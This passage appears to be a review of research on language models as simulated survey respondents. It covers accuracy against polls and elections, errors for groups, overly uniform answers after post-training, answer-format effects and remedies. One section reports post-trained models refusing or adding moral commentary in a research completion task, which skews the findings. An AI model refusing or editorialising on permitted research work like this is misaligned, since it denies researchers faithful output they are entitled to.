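1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, each with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Add facts about the area where each one lives, such as median income and the 2020 presidential vote.
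3. Predict each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits, using statistical models that Verasight fitted to about 15,000 of its survey interviews.
4. Give the whole profile to GPT-5.4 and ask for the probability of each answer to 16 questions.
5. Weight the results to match known population totals, as a pollster would.

Morris and colleagues call the simulated people digital twins, although the term isn't strictly accurate because no real person gave the combination of answers in the profile. They compared the estimates with the pooled answers of the 15,000 human respondents.

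The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied about sevenfold between questions. The last column of the table shows roughly how many people a survey would need to sample to match the model's error on each question. This estimate assumes an answer that 40% of the public gives, for which a sample of n people misses by 0.8 × √(0.24/n) on average. The sample sizes would be smaller for rarer answers.

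| Question | Average error (points) | Random respondents with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 | 470 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 | 350 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 20 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 | 18 |
| Chance of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 | 15 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 | 13 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 | 9 |

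The lower rows are similar to the 6 to 23 random respondents that single models have matched on older surveys. The top two rows are far better, and Morris and colleagues call that result impressive. They attribute it to the kind of question. They estimate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and in the vote for Congress, and the language model has learned these relationships well. Knowing someone's party helps much less in predicting whether they have heard about a military operation or how they would trade one part of the budget against another.

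This makes the accurate results less valuable than they look, because the simulation performs best on questions that existing polls already answer well. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, for example, and anyone who wants this month's figure can look up a recent poll. A client would have the most reason to pay for an estimate when no earlier poll exists, but that is where the simulation performs worst.

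Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Repeating a simulation does not reveal such errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They compared three human samples with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and found that the synthetic samples could come to reproduce their own results well without matching the human results equally well.

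Two changes did help THESEUS. Asking the model to reason through a person's party, ideology, voting history and media habits before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. An optional "anchor" also helped, especially on difficult questions about recent events. For this, the model researches the topic and estimates the national percentages directly. The software then shifts every simulated person's probability p by the same amount c on the log-odds scale,

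log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + c

and chooses c so that the national total lands halfway between the original estimate and the direct one. Direct estimates also beat personas in the test by Jang and colleagues, so the improvement is no surprise. But the anchor can only correct the total. Because everyone gets the same shift, the log-odds gap between any two simulated people stays exactly as it was, and so does any mistake in that gap.

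Morris and colleagues found that the attitudes they predicted in the third step missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points. They subtracted this from the total error of 6.6 points and attributed the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That split is doubtful, because average errors on different questions don't simply add up. For example, a wrong party label might have a large effect on estimated approval of Trump and none on awareness of Venezuela.

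The comparison also favors THESEUS because the same Verasight panel supplied both the attitudes in the profiles and the answers treated as correct. Any peculiarity of that panel would appear in both. A benchmark from another pollster would be a harder test.

### The Senate elections of 2026

Election results are a benchmark that doesn't depend on any pollster. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) reports a test on 14 competitive races. Verasight generated 1,000 personas per state, matched them to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It froze the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model could not have had access to the results.

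| | Simulated voters | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulation's error of 8.3 points in the margin, or about four points in each candidate's share, was larger than the polls' 6.4. The gap is smaller than the THESEUS results on unfamiliar questions might suggest, and most of it comes from the simulation's stronger average lean (5.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the polls). The squared error is the squared average lean plus the squared variation around it, so removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls.

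Human polls had a milder version of the same problem. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls captured the direction of the result but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The simulation may have understated it more because Verasight matched its personas to 2024, a better year for Republicans, and the model then had to predict who had changed sides or stayed at home. The model made some of its largest errors on people who had not voted in 2024.

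Fourteen races are too few to show how large the gap between the methods usually is, particularly since polling errors tend to go the same way in many states at once. A difference of one winner means very little. A polling average is also a hard benchmark to match, because it combines several surveys and is normally more accurate than any one of them. But Verasight considers elections arguably a best case for synthetic responses, since party predicts so much of the vote. The simulation also relied on human surveys for its party figures, which came from Pew.

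### Evidence that models do well

The most impressive evidence for simulation comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or question wordings. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The 2024 version of the study covered 70 experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

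This is a strong result with an old model, and it doesn't contradict Pew or Verasight. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups of respondents, so any bias that is the same in both groups cancels out. Suppose 40% of people support a tax after reading one message and 48% after reading another, and a model predicts 60% and 68%. The model gets the 8-point effect exactly right, even though both of its levels of support are 20 points too high.

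Correlation also doesn't show whether a model exaggerates effects. If a model doubled the size of every effect, its correlation with the real effects would still be 1. GPT-4 tended to overstate effects in the 2024 version. That matters little to a researcher who only wants to know which of ten messages is likely to work best, but it is a problem for planning an experiment's sample size, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

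A British study also found a close match. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, in research led by the London School of Economics and New York University, a synthetic audience from the vendor Electric Twin answered a questionnaire much as 7,755 people from seven online sampling services did. The people came from opt-in panels, the research platform Prolific, services that combine several sources, and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The match shows that the synthetic audience could compete with the cheap samples that many companies buy. It is weaker evidence about the population as a whole, because a model that learned from the internet might share some of the biases of opt-in samples.

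Other favourable figures measure how well models match individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study in which twins based on interviews reached 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. However, Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a newer study in which twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Even twins that match individuals well could give wrong totals, since small errors about many people can all go in the same direction.

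### Would a simpler method do as well?

Because questionnaires are repetitive, a model can also match human answers well by recognizing questions with similar meanings, which is much simpler than understanding people. For example, a person who agrees that they would trust an automated car will probably agree that they would feel safe in one. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites work from 2014 in which similarity in meaning between questions explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a well-known leadership questionnaire.

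The researchers therefore compared three language models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) with a method that uses only similarity in meaning. For each respondent, they kept 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers and tested how well each method could fill in the rest.

The simple method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. It turns each known answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that I would trust an automated car". For a hidden question, it writes one sentence per answer option and picks the option whose sentence is closest to any of the known-answer sentences. It uses no data on the respondent's age or country, on cars, or on how other people answered.

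One of the two surveys measured attitudes to automated cars, with 22 questions and 500 respondents, and its data are freely available online. On this survey, all three language models scored a higher weighted kappa than the simple method at every level of known answers. The other survey covered light electric vehicles, with 21 questions and 426 respondents, and its data are not public. With 20% of the answers known, about four per person, none of the language models did significantly better than the simple method. With more answers known, Gemini 3.7 Flash did significantly better, GPT-5.6 Luna did so at 50% but not at 80%, and Mistral 4 Small never did.

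With 20% of the answers known, the language models also reproduced the relations between answers better than the simple method on the public survey, but worse on the unpublished one. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared the covariances in the completed data with those in the human data, using a coefficient that equals 1 when the two patterns have the same shape. The language models scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the public survey, against 0.74 for the better version of the simple method. On the unpublished survey, they scored 0.87 to 0.91, against 0.95 for the simple method.

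Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the language models may have seen the public data, or similar surveys on a popular topic, during training. When they haven't, and have few answers to work from, the models may rely on the meaning of the questions. The surveys also differ in other ways, and two narrow questionnaires aren't enough to separate these explanations. Stronger models might do better. But without the simple method as a comparison, the results on the second survey would have looked like modest evidence that language models understand respondents.

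Each task needs its own baseline. For filling in missing answers, the baseline is similarity in meaning. For predicting people's answers from a demographic profile, it is the lookup table that did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Chen and colleagues. For estimating a national percentage, it is the latest published poll on the same or a similar question. A model that can't beat its baseline costs more and is harder to interpret, but provides no additional information.

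### Which groups and countries do models get wrong?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, one of the two datasets from 2023 that began research on this question. It contains 1,498 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Santurkar and colleagues compared these answers with the probabilities that nine models assigned to each answer option. The models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. They reflected some groups poorly, including widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Models further trained on human feedback leaned more to the left than base models did, and prompting a model to answer as a member of a given group did not remove the mismatch.

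Durmus and colleagues compared a language model's answers with those of people in different countries using GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country made its answers more similar to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the answers more similar to those of people who speak it.

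These models are long obsolete, and OpinionQA mostly measured whose opinions a model expresses without a persona. The newer studies test how well a model imitates a specified person. The errors for groups have persisted on this easier test. In Verasight's first experiment, estimates for Hispanic and Black respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. THESEUS did better, with errors mostly in the high single digits for racial and age groups and between 7.6 and 9.6 points for education levels. Its errors for political parties were larger: 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats.

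Pew and Verasight appear to disagree about the direction of these errors. Smith and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In THESEUS, by contrast, Democrats were not left-leaning enough and Republicans not right-leaning enough. The Senate test also made differences between groups too small, though most were in the right direction (the correlation with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll was 0.79).

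The answer format could be part of the explanation. A model that must choose one option turns an 80% chance into a definite yes, while THESEUS records the 80%. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities and still found exaggeration.

How the profiles are built may matter more. Verasight predicts party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each from demographics and location. Among real people, the three are closely linked. If the software draws them independently, then in a demographic group where half the people voted for Trump, about half of the simulated Democrats will also have voted for Trump. A language model given such a profile would return a mixed answer, which would pull both parties' results towards the middle. Black voters and young people would be less affected, since race and age come straight from the census records.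 This fits what Morris and colleagues report as a paradox, that the model understates how united the parties are but not how united other heavily Democratic groups are. If this account is right, much of the party error comes from the profiles, and a better pipeline could remove it.

Other errors probably come from the training text. A model learns about a group from what its members write and what others write about them, and little of either exists for some groups. In the Senate test, the largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. Few people in the last two groups write much about politics. Pollsters seldom publish results for them, and even a large survey includes few members of a small group.

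When a model has little specific knowledge of a group, it has to rely on the group's label, which may bias its answers in a systematic way. Writers tend to mention that someone is Black, Republican or Catholic when it is relevant to the story, so the training text would link the label mostly with topics on which the group is distinctive. A persona prompt attaches the label to every question, including those where it hardly matters. This would explain why, in the study by Chen and colleagues, political views influenced simulated confidence in banks much more than real people's confidence.

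There is much less recent evidence for most of the world. Pew and Verasight both studied Americans, who are probably the easiest population for these models because so much English-language text and published polling is about them. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 understated disagreement in Singapore, which is also English-speaking and heavily surveyed. Good results in such places are a poor guide to how models will perform in countries whose people publish little online or where pollsters rarely work.

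### How errors about groups disappear from the total

Researchers often check a simulated survey by comparing its national totals with a published poll. Such a check can miss very large errors about groups. Take an invented policy and a model that, like THESEUS, pulls each party towards 50%:

| Group | Share of population | Real support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 85% | 71% | −14 |
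| Independents | 20% | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Republicans | 40% | 15% | 27% | +12 |
| Total | 100% | 48% | 49.2% | +1.2 |

The error in the total is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by their shares of the population: 0.4 × (−14) + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. The total would therefore look as accurate as a good poll's, even though the model is off by at least ten points for every group.

A large error about a small group can go unnoticed in the national total even when no opposite error cancels it. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model misses its opinion by 30 points, the total moves by only 1.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so comparing the two totals would not reveal the problem. To detect it, a researcher needs enough real answers from that group, which are expensive to collect.

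How far the errors cancel also depends on the mix of groups. Suppose the same model, with the same errors, simulates a state where 60% of people are Democrats, 20% independents and 20% Republicans. Real support there is 62%, but the model gives 58%. The error grows from about one point to four and changes direction. A simulation that passed a national test can therefore fail in a single state, among a company's customers, or in the same country after many people have changed party.

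## Why are the answers of chat models too uniform?

Simulated respondents agree with one another far more than people do. In the Singapore test by Lam and colleagues, the simulated answers had on average only 24% of the standard deviation of the human ones. On eight questions, seven about ethical norms and one about immigration, every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer. Homosexuality was an exception, with simulated answers that were divided and kept about 70% of the human variation. Pew also found answers that looked almost universal, which is probably another case of the same problem.

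The problem appeared in early work with ChatGPT, when Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had it rate 11 social and political groups while imitating respondents to the American National Election Studies. According to *Survey Respondent Surrogates?* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the ratings looked much like real people's but varied considerably less. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a later, much larger study in which digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

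### How post-training concentrates the answers

Developers train a base model with log-loss, which rewards it for preserving the disagreement in its training text. Suppose that people in the text say they trust vaccines "a lot" 60% of the time, "some" 30% and "none" 10%. The average loss is 0.90 if the model's probabilities match these shares, but rises to 1.25 if the model exaggerates the most common answer and gives probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%.

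In post-training, by contrast, developers aim for one good reply. Besides rewarding what raters prefer, they usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The solution gives each answer y a new probability

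new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for that answer and ∝ means "after rescaling so that everything adds up to 1". Because the reward enters through an exponential, modest differences matter a lot. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 2β, its odds against the other answer increase about 7.4 times.

An opinion question has no correct answer, but raters can still favour some opinions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that raters consistently prefer familiar, conventional text to equally valid but less typical text, so training on even a perfect model of their preferences would narrow the output. If the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the old probability, the formula above raises every old probability to the same power. The table uses a power of 3. It also shows a second invented case, in which raters like measured answers and training multiplies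 the weight of "some" by eight.

| | "A lot" | "Some" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training that favours typical answers | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| The same model at temperature 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training that favours measured answers | 19.4% | 77.4% | 3.2% |
| The same model at temperature 3 | 31.9% | 50.6% | 17.5% |

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature of 0 the software always selects the most probable token.

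In the first case, a temperature of 3 exactly reverses the distortion. But a researcher could only know to use 3 by comparing the output with human answers, and the next question might need 1.5 or 5. In the second case, no temperature works, because raising it flattens the distribution without changing the ranking of the options. "Some" remains the most likely answer, and "a lot" never rises above 34%. High temperatures also give more probability to tokens that aren't answers.

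In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on two chat models that had received further training on survey data. This changed only 3.7% of one model's answers and 7.1% of the other's, and both models stayed practically as far from the human distributions as before. Ziaei didn't test higher temperatures, which might have done more. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with GPT-3.5, which matched the overall answers to a Bank of England survey quite well after temperature tuning. The findings are compatible, because someone who already has the human distribution can search for the temperature that comes closest to it.

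Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between pre-training and preference training to the errors each penalises. Pre-training heavily penalises a model for giving no probability to something people do say, but preference training barely penalises it for omitting an acceptable answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because both objectives are optimised when the model matches its target exactly. The targets also differ, since the one in preference training already includes the raters' preferences.

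### What post-training gains and loses

Post-training makes models worse at some survey questions but better at others. Hu and colleagues used SimBench to measure where it helps. This benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and risky choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each test case gives the model a question and a description of the group that answered it, such as US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the model has to predict how that group's answers divide. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 cases about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, using the questions on which groups differ most.

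Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagree. Their measure is normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

where p is the share choosing each of the K options. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers split equally. For the 60/30/10 question, it is 0.82.

On questions where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Post-training therefore tends to lower the score when opinion is more evenly divided than that, as it is on many issues pollsters ask about.

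Post-training still had a positive net effect. In a statistical decomposition, the narrower output of post-trained models accounted for −1.74 points, and everything else, probably mostly their better ability to follow instructions, accounted for +6.46.

However, these figures combine the effects of post-training and of a different way of getting predictions. Hu and colleagues read the base models' option probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because many post-trained models' option probabilities scored worse than giving every option an equal share. The measured benefit of post-training therefore includes the benefit of asking for percentages, which researchers don't get when they give a chat model personas and collect single answers.

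Ziaei tested one family of models at each stage of training. The models answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, based on descriptions of about 60 words that covered age, sex, religion, trust and general values. The table shows the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, calculated within each country and question. A value of 1 is ideal.

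| Stage | Answers matching the person's own | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

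Half of the spread in answers disappeared in the first stage of training, when the model learned to imitate chosen examples, but accuracy barely improved. The loss of spread was much larger for countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia than for Western countries, although the base model had no such gap.

Ziaei's result conflicts with Slocum and colleagues, who blame preference training and report, citing earlier work, that training on examples alone does not reduce variety. Slocum and colleagues measure how much a model's texts vary when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, whereas Ziaei took only the most probable answer for each persona, so the spread comes entirely from differences between personas. SimBench gives some support to Ziaei's order of events. The score of the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters fell from 15.9 to 11.3 after training on examples, then rose to 19.8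 after training on preferences. The preference formula therefore describes only part of how variety is lost.

### Refusals, moralising and missing hostility

Some opinions disappear because assistants avoid expressing them. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. In the first of two tests, each model completed 450 short texts. In each text, a person states their identity and says that they like, dislike or feel neutral about a group, and the text stops just before they give an opinion of it. GPT-4o classified the completions and agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

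Given the same text, post-trained models added moral commentary in about 40% of cases and base models in about 1%. The post-trained models also refused up to ten times as often as the base models, which refused in 2% of cases. When Lyman and colleagues told the post-trained models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant, almost a quarter of the models' completions still contained remarks typical of an assistant.

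Even with that instruction, the post-trained models were less faithful than the base models to the person described. Nearly 80% of the base models' completions agreed with the stated attitude, almost 20 percentage points more than for the post-trained models. A third of the texts expressed dislike, and about a third of the base models' completions were negative, compared with only 9% of the post-trained models' completions. If a model removes hostile answers and keeps friendly ones, it shifts the average as well as narrowing the distribution, so a researcher studying prejudice would find too little of it.

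SimBench shows a similar weakness. On questions about manipulative personality traits, belief in conspiracies, and which jokes people find funny, even the best models often predicted responses less accurately than a guess that gives every answer option an equal share.

The second test by Lyman and colleagues was more favourable to post-training. The models imitated 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Refusals almost vanished. Post-trained models matched the human link between a writer's party and choice of words better than base models did, but their words were too positive and not extreme enough. The human respondents described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, a difference that base models reproduced and post-trained models greatly reduced. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better in general,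 and that researchers should first test candidate models on their own task.

### Uniformity that post-training doesn't explain

A method with no post-training can produce answers that are too uniform. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with a random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees. The language models' answers had 67% to 85% of the variance of human answers, and the random forest's had 72%. Both methods predict answers from limited profiles, and the best predictions vary less than real answers.

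The same work tried removing the models' refusal behaviour by editing their internal workings. This increased the variance ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss but reduced it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Google's Gemma 3. Safety training therefore can't be a simple, general cause of the lost variety.

Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from the 60-word descriptions would have only about 31% of the human standard deviation. The ordinary chat models in the same test varied more than that, with 58% to 87%, but they guessed poorly. Always giving the most common answer to each question was right 52.6% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time and the other chat models did worse. Some of their variety was therefore error rather than real differences between people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) likewise found that a small Llama model gave less uniform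 answers than larger ones but was often less accurate. A spread close to the human one is necessary, but it doesn't show that a model assigns unusual opinions to the right people.

### Order, labels and answer formats

A survey answer also depends on how the researcher presents the options and extracts a choice. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. The models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old. All of them tended strongly to choose the option labelled "A", even when it didn't come first. People also favour some positions in a list, but they don't favour a particular letter wherever it appears.

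Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the answers in many orders and averaged the results to separate the effect of an option's content from that of its label. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% when it is option A and 60% when it is option B. The average is 70%, so the model favours "yes". If the probabilities are instead 70% and 30%, the average is 50%, and the apparent opinion came entirely from the label.

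After this correction, the base models gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question. In the census, about half of people are female and most women have not given birth in the past year, but the models' answers were about equally spread on both questions. This casts doubt on some early findings about whose opinions models reflect, because a model that answers almost at random will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent similarity on other surveys too. However, they did not use personas for their main results, and a description of a person gives a model more information to base its answers on.

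The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues shows how much the method of extracting an answer matters for personas. They tried eight methods on the 2016 US election, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and American questions on social change. They measured individual accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the options so that small parties counted as much as large ones. On the German elections, F1 scores differed by more than 0.35 even among the setups that beat randomly shuffled human answers.

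With other choices held constant, forcing the model to pick one of the listed options scored higher than reading its probabilities for them, by 0.15 on the US election and by 0.24 and 0.22 on the German ones. The two methods didn't differ significantly on the questions about social change. Letting the model write out its reasoning first didn't consistently help, though it did in Verasight's test of THESEUS.

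Ahnert and colleagues also presented the options as words or as letters, each in the original and the reversed order. The table shows how well a model's answers for the same person agreed across these four versions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Way of getting the answer | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion |
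|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Forced choice of one listed option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Stated percentages | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Even with the best methods, the format of the question changed many individual answers. Human questionnaires also have order effects, but survey designers have decades of evidence on how large these effects usually are.

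Chat models also choose "don't know" too rarely, and the evidence above doesn't settle how to get a realistic share of these answers. Sharpening would explain part of the shortage, because "don't know" is usually a minority answer. In the example above, training that favoured typical answers reduced a 10% option to 0.4%. Raters presumably also prefer assistants that answer a question to those that decline. Ahnert and colleagues left out people with no recorded answer to the simulated questions, so their comparison can't show which method handles non-answers best.

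### Remedies without survey training

Using the **base model**, the version from before post-training, restores variety, but often too much of it. Of all the models in Ziaei's test, including those with survey training, the base model came closest to the human distributions, yet its spread was 22% too large. Its average error for individuals was also larger than that of most chat models.

Base models follow instructions less well than chat models. They continue text, so a researcher has to write the prompt as an unfinished document. In the task with four words, five of the six base models that Lyman and colleagues used gave the words and then kept writing, sometimes until they reached the length limit. The sixth usually stopped after one word. Researchers also have fewer base models to choose from, and all those in SimBench were openly available.

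Asking a chat model what percentage of respondents would choose each answer is the easiest remedy. In SimBench, every post-trained model that Hu and colleagues tested both ways did much better with stated percentages than with option probabilities. To get individual records with a realistic spread, a researcher can ask for percentages for each persona and draw one answer at random, weighted by those percentages.

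Random draws make individual predictions less accurate. GPT-4o showed no variation on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, although Kenyans gave an average of 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never". Asking the model for a distribution of answers and drawing from it restored the spread but reduced the share of correct individual answers by 12 percentage points. That loss hardly matters for estimating a population's opinions. A more serious problem is that when each answer is drawn separately, only the profile connects a person's answers, so two opinions that go together for any other reason will look unrelated.

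Averaging answers over different option orders removes the bias that order causes. Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so asking every persona every version takes many queries. Giving each persona one random order requires no extra queries and cancels the bias in the total, though not in the individual records. On an ordered scale, only the original and reversed orders make sense. Averaging can't make the answers informative if the model's choices depended only on order, and base models end up choosing each option nearly equally often.

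**Rescaling.** A researcher can stretch the simulated answers until they vary as much as human ones. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, propose a workflow of this kind after testing five chat models on ratings of imaginary families in China and the United States. The models' ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. In its simplest form, rescaling replaces each answer x with

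m + (s_human / s_model) × (x − m)

where m is the average simulated answer and the two s are standard deviations. For a variance of 1.1 and a target of 2.5, the factor is 1.5.

Rescaling requires human data to set the target variance, and it doesn't correct errors in the average. It can also produce answers beyond the end of the scale, and it can't help when all the simulated answers are identical, as on eight of the Singapore questions. Stretching the whole sample widens the gaps between groups by the same factor, which adds to the error if the model already exaggerates them. Peng and colleagues include a step that avoids this by restoring the variance within subgroups, but it requires reliable human data for every subgroup.

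**Mixing two models.** Ziaei sent a random 5% of the questions to a smaller chat model and the rest to a larger one with survey training. This raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 of the human level and reduced accuracy from 58.3% to 57.0%. The smaller model was right only 39% of the time on its own, so much of the added variety probably consists of mistakes. (Whether survey training itself narrows the answers is in dispute: Ziaei found that it usually did, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite.)

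Developers could also preserve variety during post-training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that rewards the least common of the good replies instead of the best one, and reports more varied personas and stories without a loss of quality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes splitting the KL penalty in two so that developers can control variety separately. Both methods require access to the training process. More variety also doesn't guarantee that each answer gets the correct share of responses, since a model that gave every option an equal chance would produce very varied answers but usually the wrong shares.

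A model may give uniform answers because it has memorised a published figure. Dalloul and Pfeifer investigated this in *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026). In 2020, the typical American in a Federal Reserve survey expected inflation of about 3%, as did the typical respondent simulated with Llama 3. But the human answers ranged from about −25% to 27%, while 95% of the simulated ones fell within a range of two percentage points. Telling the model not to look up statistics made no difference. One of the two researchers summarises the study in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026).

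Dalloul and Pfeifer therefore trained a small Llama model to forget the official inflation figures and the published survey averages. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model so that it predicts those figures worse. The other, negative preference optimisation, treats them as replies to avoid. Before this training, none of the simulated answers were more than three points from the most common one. After training with either method, 43% were, compared with 44% of the human answers. They also trained the model on survey data to preserve its other abilities, so forgetting may not explain all of the change.

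The two methods performed very differently in a simulated experiment in which people received information about inflation and could revise their expectations. After negative preference optimisation, the model's revisions were almost the same whatever information it received. After gradient ascent, most of the simulated people lowered their expectations when they read about past inflation or the Federal Reserve's target, as real people did. The model also produced a realistic amount of disagreement, but it gave college graduates the highest expectations, which does not match the human pattern. Unlearning also requires researchers to have a model whose weights they can change and to know in advance which figures it should forget.

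## Will larger general-purpose models meet the requirements without special training?

Anyone who pays to build a model for survey research is betting that next year's general-purpose models won't do the job as well. If fidelity to human answers rises with general capability, the large developers will match the specialized model as a by-product of other work and soon make it obsolete. But if fidelity is a separate skill, general-purpose models could become far better at mathematics and programming without getting better at predicting, for example, how Nigerians feel about their police.

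Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that larger models simulate people better on most tasks, but that the improvement is less dependable for populations that rarely appear in English-language web text.

### From compute to accuracy

The models had three kinds of task:

- For the World Values Survey, they predicted how answers divide within a narrow group, such as religious, working-class millennial women with primary education in rural Bangladesh. The groups came from 17 countries and regions, and at least 30 members of each had answered the question.
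- For Psych-101, a collection of transcribed psychology experiments, they predicted a participant's next choice, often which of several options to press to win points.
- For Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study with six waves of interviews from 1986 to 2019, they predicted a person's 2019 answer from earlier ones. One question asks how often the person telephones friends, neighbours or relatives.

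Ziems and colleagues first used 85 small models with the same architecture and the same source of web text, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The number of operations, called compute, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text, so one budget can pay for a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot. For each budget, they compared several such combinations, kept the most efficient one, and fitted

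log(L) = α + β log(C)

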